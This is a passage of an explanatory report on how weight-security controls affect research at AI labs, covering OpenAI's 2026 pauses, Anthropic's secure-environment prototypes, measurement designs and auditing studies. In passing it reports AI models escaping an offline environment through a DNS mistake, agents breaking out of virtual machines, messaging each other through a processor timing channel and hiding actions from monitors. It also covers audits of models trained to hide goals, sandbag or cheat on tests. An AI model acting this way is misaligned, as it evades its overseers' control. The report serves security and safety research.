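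2. **Find the blocked task.** The researchers turn out to be running the same prompts on ten checkpoints to see when a behaviour first appeared. The access service handles one checkpoint per request, and each request takes four hours.
3. **Provide a faster approved route.** Engineers add an operation to the mediated API that runs a set of prompts on every checkpoint in a training run. Until it is ready, one approval covers all ten checkpoints for a week, inside the enclave. Bartsch and Sasse advise keeping the procedure for changing access policies lightweight, so that a fix like this doesn't take months.
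4. **Close the old route.** Once the new operation works, the team deletes the 14 copies and blocks the shared server from reading checkpoints. If it did this first, the researchers would have to find another workaround to meet their deadlines.
5. **Remove rules that protect little.** For each rule the researchers complain about, the team asks which attack it stops and whether another control already stops it. A written justification for every chart of average scores would probably fail this test.
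6. **Measure again.** A month later, the team counts the copies, times the requests and talks to the same researchers. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints proves little. The number of copies might also have fallen because people hide them better.

The researchers should hear what changed as a result. Eight people in the multinational study said the company seemed to ignore the problems they reported, and staff who expect to be ignored have little reason to keep reporting. Team leaders also need to hear about the changes, because new researchers will probably ask them, rather than the security department, where to find a checkpoint.

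The evidence that this kind of repair works is weaker than the evidence that workarounds exist. In 2014, Kirlappos and colleagues were still negotiating with companies to test solutions based on their findings. An AI company that adopts the procedure should therefore treat each change as a trial and be ready to reverse it.

### Making the protected route the easiest one

A central service for running or training models can avoid much of this trouble if researchers find it easier to use than direct access. Nineteen people in the multinational study said they behaved securely because it took little effort or came with some other part of their work. One described a new office that hardly needed a clear-desk rule because desks weren't assigned, and nobody could leave papers out overnight when someone else might sit there the next day.

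A service that keeps the example model loaded has a similar advantage. A researcher who otherwise spends 13 minutes loading it five times a day would save over an hour a day and have no reason to keep a private copy. Anthropic's interpretability team came to prefer Garcon for the same reason. A training API like Tinker can also spare researchers the work of managing a large group of chips.

The service has to stay better than working from a private copy of the weights. A team will keep a copy as a backup if the service is often down or lacks an operation the team uses every day. The service's engineers should therefore watch for people who stop using it as closely as they watch for crashes. The company also has to remove the old way of accessing the weights, however popular the service becomes.

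### Does accommodating users weaken security?

Security staff have good reason to worry about this approach. Almost every request for an exception sounds reasonable, but granting many of them can leave a company with no effective control. Users also misjudge risks, as the employee with the memory stick did. Researchers may believe that an old checkpoint is harmless when it would be valuable to a thief.

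Kirlappos and colleagues reject a trade-off between security and usability, and argue that security measures people can't use "will not work as intended, period". This is too strong, because a hardware cap on outbound data works whether or not researchers like it. Their argument is much better for controls that depend on cooperation, such as careful approvals, honest descriptions of a job or keeping credentials private. Sasse points out that the idea dates back to at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed ease of use among the requirements for a military cipher.

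A company can accommodate researchers without weakening its protection of the weights. Hiring more reviewers, for example, shortens the wait for approval without giving an attacker any new way in. Granting everyone a month's access also shortens the wait, but an attacker who takes over any of those accounts can then read the weights at any time that month. Before accepting a change, the security team should ask what it would newly allow a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account to do.

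Sometimes no faster route will be acceptable, and researchers will have to live with the delay. Beautement and colleagues advise using the compliance budget where compliance matters most, and requiring a second person to approve exports of weights is a good use of it. The company should explain the threat behind the rule, since the password study suggests that people put up with more when they understand the reason. It can also enforce the rule more strictly once ordinary tasks have a workable route, because the few people who still bypass it will be easier to find and will have less excuse.

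## Measuring what the controls cost research

A security team that fixes a slow control needs to know whether the fix worked, and a company deciding how strict its research environment should be needs to know how much research it will lose to the controls. OpenAI and Anthropic both published information about this loss in 2026, including dates, reasons and one estimate of extra computing, but neither gave a figure for the research lost.

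### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures for either, so the best available guide to their size is the record of what OpenAI stopped.

The first stoppage came after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI paused frontier models in research clusters. OpenAI restored a limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

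OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced another pause on 7 August, for internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold beyond the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

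On 20 September, a model escaped its offline environment through a mistake in the settings for DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused frontier training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

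| Work that stopped | When it resumed | Published length |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | One workload at a time | None |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | By 18 August | Two weeks |
| Astra work below the new security standard | As each workload met the standard; many were still waiting on 18 August | None |
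| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | None |
| Frontier training and internal use, after the September escape | 1 October | 11 days |

To resume, a workload had to use a stronger sandbox for any code written by a model and for ordinary software that a model could compromise through its output. Such software might include a grading program that opens files the model has written. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was also running workloads in virtual machines, which separate a program from the underlying computer, and had cut entire clusters off from the internet.

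These pauses are a poor measure of how much protecting weights from theft slows research. OpenAI stopped the work mainly to contain its own models, and used the time to extend its monitoring and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. A company that only wanted to prevent staff from copying checkpoints could have skipped some of this, but it would still have needed the isolated networks and reduced privileges, and adapting existing research to them would have taken time.

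The length of a pause is also a poor measure of how much research a company lost. OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and a run that starts three weeks late still produces its results. The loss is greater if other experiments were waiting for those results.

### A sudden pause and a permanent slowdown

The two pauses with published lengths add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, for any reinforcement learning that both of them stopped. A mature environment might never cause such a stoppage but could slow work slightly every day. If it slowed research by 10%, the loss would match the pauses after:

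25 days ÷ 0.10 = 250 days

After a little over eight months, the small permanent slowdown would have delayed research more than both pauses. A company that judges its environment by the first month's disruption could therefore miss most of the delay.

In August, OpenAI published an estimate that its ongoing monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the inference it monitored, though the share varied substantially between workloads. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

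The effect on research depends on how much of a run is inference. Suppose generating answers takes 60% of the computing in a reinforcement learning run, and training on them takes the other 40%:

0.60 × 20% = 12% more computing per run
1 ÷ 1.12 = 0.89, so the same chips complete about 11% fewer runs

A team with spare chips would lose much less. But any team can lose time to false alarms, because staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI did not publish how often this happens.

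Other costs are harder to classify. OpenAI built an "offline world" of saved web pages, where models can practise browsing without accessing real websites. Building it was a one-off expense, but keeping the pages up to date is a continuing one. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". The saved pages may not be good enough for the remaining evaluations, and OpenAI hasn't said how many there are.

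Testing the environment also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it had reserved "substantial compute" for continuous attacks on its own defences. During the September pause, teams of AI agents found ways out of virtual machines and a way to message each other through the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI used their findings to strengthen its defences before resuming training.

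The environment was probably still changing after that. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Anyone who measured research output that autumn would have found it hard to separate the output lost to repairs from the output lost to the finished environment.

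In its newest statement, from 18 November, OpenAI said that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These requirements include a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. Slower releases are a real disadvantage for the company, but they don't necessarily mean that researchers complete fewer experiments.

### Anthropic's prototype environments

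Anthropic set out to measure the effect of security on productivity directly. Its first goal, dated February 2026, was to choose and start some ambitious security projects by 1 April. One candidate was the mock secure research environment, meant partly to show "what the productivity impact would be" under extreme security. Another was a study of whether confidential computing could protect models throughout their development.

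Anthropic picked the mock environment in April and set a deadline of 15 May for the first phase, which was to produce an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May it postponed the deadline to 30 September, explaining that it had moved the relevant resources to a wide range of more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. The delay shows a burden that research output doesn't capture, since studying strict security requires engineers who are also needed for other security work.

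In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built the prototypes, investigated which systems would take longest to adapt to an air-gapped network (one with no outside connection), listed the controls it would need, and begun introducing them in its working systems. Anthropic's update gives no figures from the planned cost analysis. It describes the workloads as a test of "what productivity cost they'll incur", which suggests that the measurement was unfinished. The public roadmap is redacted in places, so staff may know more.

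Even a published figure for how much the prototypes slowed research would be an imperfect guide. Anthropic put little work into matching physical controls, so the prototypes leave out the time people would spend entering guarded rooms or waiting for an escort. A very small trial also can't reproduce the queue that forms when hundreds of researchers need the same approvers. But the first users of any new system run into faults that later users never see, which makes the environment look slower to work in than it would become.

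Anthropic now plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Serving a finished model is predictable and involves much less trial and error than research, so the plan doesn't resolve the doubts Anthropic expressed in May about isolated networks.

### What experts expect

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, judged that ASL-4, the security standard Anthropic then planned to adopt after ASL-3, was roughly the most a company could do before security heavily interfered with its research. His position lets him see how researchers work every day, so his judgement deserves some weight. But he described the essay as his best guess at the time about what a developer would need to accomplish, and he wrote it before AI agents did much of the programming at frontier AI companies. Agents could make strict controls easier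 to work under by handling tedious requests, or harder by submitting far more code for review.

Other experts provide less information. RAND's experts disagreed about whether the output limits RAND lists for SL4 would hinder legitimate work, and the SL5 Task Force's draft doesn't estimate how much its rules would slow research. Volkov and colleagues asked about productivity in secure rooms but didn't answer the question.

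According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would essentially mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the security benefits would justify this burden for a company that did it alone.

Adler's argument applies to a full air gap, which would prevent researchers from connecting to the cluster remotely. OpenAI has since cut its training clusters off from the internet, but this is a weaker form of isolation if staff can still reach them over a private link. OpenAI's experience therefore can't settle whether he is right about stricter designs.

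InfoCom also quotes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who explained in September why the company couldn't simply disconnect its models. Training depended on many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers were building, changing and testing the environments. This suggests that much of the burden on research comes from finding and replacing connections that people already rely on. A company that designed its research systems for isolation from the start would probably face less of that burden.

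### Economists in secure rooms

Economists have worked under comparable restrictions for decades. Approved researchers can study the US Census Bureau's confidential records about businesses and households through Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. They traditionally had to travel to one of these secure facilities, and staff check their results before release.

Abhishek Nagaraj and Matteo Tranchero studied the effect of this access in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (2023). Because the centres opened in different places in different years, Nagaraj and Tranchero could compare economists who had gained a nearby centre with those who had not. Empirical researchers with a new centre nearby published more articles in leading journals, and policy documents cited their work more often. The benefits also reached economists who did not use the confidential data.

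Opening a new centre made travel easier but left the approval rules in place. The study is therefore good evidence that the convenience of secure access affects how much research people produce. It also suggests that, when measuring how its controls affect research, an AI company should count both the people who use the protected model and the colleagues who may depend on their findings.

The results can't be converted into a percentage for AI labs. The economists gained access to data that had been hard to reach, whereas staff at an AI company would lose some of their existing access. Economists also take years to publish a paper, while an AI researcher may run several experiments in a day. The study's design is more useful to AI labs than its results, because a company can also introduce a secure environment to different teams at different times.

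### What to count

An AI company could start with four measures, most of which its existing systems can record automatically:

| Measure | How to count it | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first result | Days from writing down a question to the first output that bears on it | Starting the clock only after access arrives |
| Completed experiments | Runs that finished and addressed a stated question | Counting failed runs, or one run split into several |
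| Approval waits | Hours from request to decision, including nights and weekends | Reporting only the average, which hides the longest waits |
| Abandoned projects | Planned projects that stopped or moved to a weaker model, with the reason | Relying on logs, which miss projects that never started |

For the last measure, each team can write a short list of planned experiments every three months and later record what happened to each one. Some projects will fail for scientific reasons under any controls, so the company should start collecting these lists before it changes them, to have a baseline for comparison.

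The measures need to be read together, because the average time to a first result can fall when a team abandons its slow projects. Suppose a team has ten projects, five that normally take 4 days to produce a first result and five that take 12, for an average of 8 days. After the move to the secure environment, the quick projects take 5 days each and the team abandons the slow ones. Every project has slowed down or stopped, but the average falls to 5 days, so research appears to be faster. The company can avoid this mistake by including unfinished projects in the calculation as still waiting for a first result.

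The count of completed experiments needs a similar check now that AI agents can start hundreds of runs. An agent might launch 50 runs that differ in only one setting, and counting each as a separate experiment would hide a fall in the number of questions the team answered.

### Moving teams in stages

A company that moves all its teams to a secure environment on the same day can only compare research output in the weeks before and after the move. That comparison is unreliable because output also changes for other reasons, such as new chips, better coding agents or a conference deadline.

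A company with 12 teams could randomly assign them to three groups of four, then move one group into the secure environment every eight weeks. The teams still waiting show roughly what would have happened without the move. If managers chose the order, they would tend to move the teams with the simplest work first, making the environment look less disruptive to research than it is.

Before the first move, teams in both groups average 40 completed runs a week. Afterwards, the teams that moved average 34, while the others rise to 42:

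Change in the teams that moved: 34 − 40 = −6
Change in the other teams: 42 − 40 = +2
Estimated effect: −6 − 2 = −8 runs a week

The estimated loss is 8 runs per team, or 19% of the 42 that the moved teams would presumably have completed otherwise. A before-and-after comparison would have shown a loss of only 6. If better coding agents had raised everyone's output more, the moved teams might have completed more runs than before, and the company could have concluded that the controls had not reduced output.

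The estimate is accurate only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the move. If the moved teams leave behind chips that the other teams then use, the move itself causes part of the other teams' rise. If that accounted for one of the two extra runs, the true loss would be 7. Teams may also rush to finish experiments just before they move, which raises their starting average and exaggerates the fall. Leaving out the last two weeks before the move reduces this exaggeration.

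Twelve teams are also too few for a precise answer. Suppose each team's average normally changes by different amounts from one period to the next, with a standard deviation of 6 runs. With four moved teams and eight waiting:

Standard error = 6 × √(1/4 + 1/8) = 3.7 runs

The 95% range would extend about 8 runs either side of the estimate, from no loss to a loss of 16 runs. Moving the later groups adds more comparisons and narrows the range. A company should therefore avoid announcing a 19% loss after eight weeks, or cancelling the project because of that figure.

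The estimate also depends on when the runs are counted. Moved teams might average 26 runs in the first month, while people learn the new tools, and 38 after six months. If the other teams stayed at 42, the estimated loss would fall from 16 runs to 4. The first-month loss mostly reflects the disruption of moving, and the six-month figure is closer to the lasting loss. But measuring the lasting loss requires some teams to wait six months before they move, and they keep their old access to the weights until then. A company that faces an urgent threat may reasonably decide not to wait and accept a less certain estimate.

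To find out which control causes the loss, the company needs to introduce some controls separately. It could block outbound traffic for one group first and add job review a month later. If most of the loss occurs in the first month, better package mirrors may help more than extra reviewers. The company should also break the results down by type of research, because an average loss of 8 runs could mean that every team is slightly slower or that one team can hardly work at all.

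## Whether safety research loses more than capabilities research

If a secure environment slows some research more than others, it would be especially worrying if safety research were slowed the most. Capabilities researchers try to make models better at their tasks, while safety researchers look for dangerous behaviour and ways to prevent it. Slowing both equally would leave safety researchers no further behind the models they study, but slowing safety research more would leave the company with a poorer understanding of its next model, even as it protects its weights.

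Safety research would lose more than capabilities research if its projects more often need restricted access to study a model's internals, unusual checkpoints or versions without safeguards. It would also lose more if safety teams have fewer engineers to adapt their tools to the new environment. A company can fix that shortage within weeks by reassigning engineers, but the projects would still need restricted access.

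### The opposing case

Much safety research needs only a model's answers or the ability to fine-tune it, and a mediated API can offer both. Capabilities research includes work that no fixed set of operations supports, such as writing new kernels or trying a new architecture. It also depends on quick trial and error, which reviews slow the most.

Safety researchers can also develop their methods on open-weight models. A lie detector that works on several open models may need only a short test on the frontier model.

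Theft would itself harm safety research. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers of openly released models can't see how people use them, and that a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. A company whose model is stolen faces the same problems. If its safety team finds a dangerous flaw a month after the theft, it can correct the company's copies but not the thief's.

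This argument justifies some loss of research, but perhaps not much. Suppose strict controls cut the chance of a theft in a given year from 10% to 4%, and a theft would make half of the safety team's work useless. On average the controls save 3% of the work (6 percentage points × 50%), so a team that loses more than 3% of its output to them is worse off by this measure. The harm a stolen model could do to everyone else is the better reason to prevent theft.

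### A simple model of the loss

A short formula shows how the two kinds of research could fare differently under the same controls:

output = 1 − (share of work affected × loss on that work)

An output of 100% is what the team would complete without the controls. Suppose they affect 60% of a safety team's work and 15% of a capabilities team's, and each team loses 40% on the affected part:

Safety team: 1 − (0.60 × 0.40) = 76%
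Capabilities team: 1 − (0.15 × 0.40) = 94%

A good interface might cut the loss on affected work to 10%. The result depends on who gets it:

| Who gets the interface | Safety team's output | Capabilities team's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 76% | 94% | 18 points |
| Both teams | 94% | 98.5% | 4.5 points |
| Only the capabilities team | 76% | 98.5% | 22.5 points |
| Only the safety team | 94% | 94% | None |

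All these figures are hypothetical. When both teams lose the same percentage on affected work, the gap between their losses equals that percentage multiplied by the difference in the share of each team's work that is affected. The team with the larger affected share therefore loses more, and the gap grows with the percentage. A better interface that cuts the loss on affected work from 40% to 10% removes three quarters of the gap. Without it, the company would have to reduce the affected share of safety work from 60% to about 26% to narrow the gap as much.

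With these shares, the safety team loses more even if the controls completely stop the affected 15% of capabilities work, because the capabilities team would still keep 85% of its output, compared with 76% for the safety team. But if the controls affected 40% of capabilities work and cut output from that part by 60%, both teams would keep 76%. The share of capabilities work affected is therefore the most important number to get right.

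The model assumes that all work is equally valuable and that projects are independent. But if the controls keep the interpretability team from finishing a probe that an evaluation relies on, they also set back the evaluation, even though they don't restrict it directly.

### How much safety work needs restricted access

The 66 safety papers that Bucknall and Trager analysed in 2023 give a rough idea of how much of a safety team's work would be affected. Twenty-five were about interpretability, and almost three quarters of the 19 alignment papers involved fine-tuning, so an environment that offered only text would have affected about 39 papers, or 59%. With a training API that suited all the alignment projects, only the interpretability papers, or 38%, would still be affected. If those projects lost 40% of their output, a group with the same mix of projects would keep 85% of its total output.

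Papers are a crude measure of work, and these are more than three years old. The sample also began with publications from five organisations, including Anthropic, which publishes a lot of interpretability research. There is no similar count for capabilities research. Redwood guesses that most capabilities research could use an interface, small models or early checkpoints, which would suggest a low share.

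"Safety research" is also too broad a category. If access limits cut the output of affected work by 40%, an interpretability team whose work is all affected would lose 40% of its output, while a team that studies only text answers would lose none. The claim that safety research loses more than capabilities research is therefore much more convincing for interpretability than for safety research as a whole.

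Interpretability is also becoming more necessary. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that evidence from interpretability appears in all the company's recent system cards, which describe how it tested each model. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that a clean test result is weak evidence because a capable model may recognise the test and hide its bad behaviour. It therefore recommends training probes on activations to check whether the model internally distinguishes tests from real use.

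Some research questions require more than one version of the model. Michaelov and colleagues note that studying how training data shapes behaviour often requires checkpoints, gradients or the data itself, and that repeating a training run with different random seeds supports stronger conclusions. Five extra runs of the example model would give the company another 5 TB of final weights to protect.

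Tse and colleagues write that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to parameters, which APIs alone don't provide. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, releases open-weight models and so has a stake in this argument. The claim is accurate for ordinary commercial APIs. A research interface that let researchers read and edit activations on the server would meet much of the need, but it wouldn't support open-ended study of weight matrices.

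### What safety researchers report about access

The online essay *Model access for third-parties* took the view that safeguards weren't yet hindering safety research, but some outside researchers disagreed in the discussion below it in 2026. One reported that safeguards against cyberattacks had been "a huge issue" for research on controlling untrustworthy models. Another, who worked on strategy, had requests blocked fairly often during about five days with Anthropic's Fable model, although the work was reviewing documents and thinking through ideas.

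Access varied between organisations and models. One participant wrote that Apollo Research had no access to a version of Fable without its strict limits on AI research. Another noted that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for a pre-release evaluation.

One participant said that fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the start of the model's answer matter much more for studying a model than for using it to speed up research. The participant also warned that even the leading company might restrict its best model to a shrinking group of employees. If the company chose that group by who was needed to build the next model, safety staff might lose access altogether. This is speculation, and nobody in the discussion reported that it had happened.

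Work that needs only text access to a model can suffer too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers got days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Researchers often shared one connection and hit its usage limit before they could finish a large evaluation. Extra capacity would help them more than deeper access.

These accounts show real losses, but they come from outsiders, who often face restrictions that a company's own staff don't. They also don't show that safety research lost more, since Fable's limits on AI research would presumably hinder outside capabilities researchers at least as much.

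### The access that recent audits used

Audits of models with planted behaviours offer a more direct test of whether access to internals helps. Sheshadri and colleagues summarise three earlier examples along with their own results from AuditBench:

| Audit | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a hidden goal, 2025 | A range of auditing tools | Three of four human teams found it |
| Search for models that deliberately did badly on tests, 2025 | Text only | Not enough to identify them |
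| Search for what a model had learned in fine-tuning, 2025 | Activations from before and after | More accurate than asking the model |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Ordinary chat | Success in 35.5% of runs |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Chat and varied raw-text prompts | 58% |
| AuditBench, 2026 | Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

AuditBench is the best evidence for the opposing case. Steering towards honesty made the AI investigator worse, partly because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Sparse autoencoders helped it find one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but two text-based tools raised this to 15. No tool that used model internals helped expose a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With a text-based tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the investigator exposed it in 14 or 15 of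 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

A better investigator might get more from the same internals. When a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The main results also come from a single base model with 70 billion parameters.

AuditBench also shows that safety research can depend on quick iteration as much as capabilities research does. It compared 13 sets of tools on 56 models, with 16 runs for each combination, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The tools that read the models' internals produced so much noise that Sheshadri and colleagues had to develop several stages of filtering by trial and error. A safety team without engineers would struggle to repeat that work every time its environment changed.

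### Open-weight models as stand-ins

In 2023, some researchers found that open models were too weak to replace frontier models in their experiments. Size is less of an obstacle now that open models such as Inkling and Kimi-K2.5 have about a trillion parameters, but models of the same size can behave differently because of their training.

Patterns of behaviour seem to carry over from open to closed models better than exact rates do. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested five open models on requests in seven ethical domains. One of them, Mistral Nemo, designed surveillance systems every time but helped with trafficking in only 26.7% of cases. Five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped less often overall but, like the open models, were most willing to help with surveillance and scientific fraud. Bugaud reached the closed models through GitHub's Copilot, which may have influenced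 their answers.

Open and proprietary models can fail at very different rates. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 23.7% for 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for 46 open ones. An older proprietary model reached 93.3%, so age matters as well as openness. A team could reasonably use open models to find topics to test on a frontier model, but not to estimate how often that model will fail.

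Interpretability results depend on details that are easier to miss. Researchers often test their tools on "model organisms", models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that this training can damage a model in ways that change how well the tools work. They took 80 organisms that followed a secret rule for decisions such as when to buy a car, and retrained each one on pairs of better and worse answers. The new versions chatted and reasoned more like the original model. The logit lens, an interpretability tool, improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general ability had recovered most.

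In another set of 19 organisms, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A damaged organism can therefore make a useful tool look useless. A tool can also look more useful than it is if training leaves an obvious trace in the activations that a real hidden goal wouldn't leave. Both sets used models with only 1 or 2 billion parameters, and correlations don't prove that the damage caused the difference.

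Wang and colleagues recommend moving an organism's weights part of the way back towards the original model. For an adapter, this only means reducing its strength:

W′ = W + q × (α/r)BA, with q between 0 and 1

The parameter q sets the strength of the planted behaviour, from 0, where the model is unchanged, to 1, where the behaviour is at full strength. A training API could let researchers set q without showing them the model's weights, W. They could then build a realistic model organism from the company's own frontier model and check whether a tool developed on open models still works on it.

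### Who waited longest at OpenAI

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the closest available comparison, and they are evidence against the claim that safety research loses more. The longest delay OpenAI described was to a large reinforcement learning run, which is capabilities research. In August, OpenAI also wrote that it was moving safety and alignment workloads to its new secure environments first.

But OpenAI didn't say how many of the workloads still on hold were for safety research, or how well the ones it had moved were running. The pauses also had purposes other than protecting weights. No published study appears to compare safety and capabilities research under the same controls.

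### Remedies and their security costs

**Priority queues.** Moving safety teams first, as OpenAI did, adds little risk if their work goes through the same checks as everyone else's. In the hypothetical example, giving the interface only to the safety team closes the gap completely. Other teams may label their projects as safety research to get priority, so someone outside the team should decide which projects qualify. Going first may slow safety teams down unless engineers are there to fix early faults.

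A company could assign two engineers to adapt interpretability tools for the enclave. They would need to run code beside the weights, which would give an attacker two more people to target. But if their work let 20 safety researchers give up that access, 18 fewer people would have it. Other staff should review the engineers' code, because a mistake in a shared tool could distort many results.

Standing permission for named projects would save researchers from asking again for every experiment, but a stolen account would be useful for much longer. One two-hour grant a week adds up to 26 hours over 13 weeks, while permission for the whole period lasts 2,184 hours, 84 times as long. The company can limit the danger by granting permission for certain operations rather than for files, so that a thief with the account can query the model but can't copy it.

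This kind of permission would also suit research on models without safeguards. The permission should specify the people, the model and the topic, and the company should log every answer. OpenAI and Anthropic already let outside organisations apply for fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, but one participant in the access discussion knew of no equivalent programme for AI research.

One team could run a shared interpretability service, a server that reads and edits activations, trains probes and stores recent results for everyone. A company that monitors its models' activations, as OpenAI does, already has part of what it needs. The main security risk is that one flaw could expose every project's data. A user with several accounts might also collect enough activations to imitate a layer. Limiting how much each person and project can collect, and deleting stored data after a few days, would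 reduce both risks.

The service could help outsiders too. One participant in the access discussion argued that the technical work needed to make fine-tuning and other interfaces safe for employees also applies to external researchers. The participant thought a company could give outsiders access without adding much risk if there were only one for every five employees.

A company that can take on only one large project should probably build this service, because once a good training API exists, most of the safety work still affected is interpretability. In the meantime, the company can give safety teams priority, which requires no new software.
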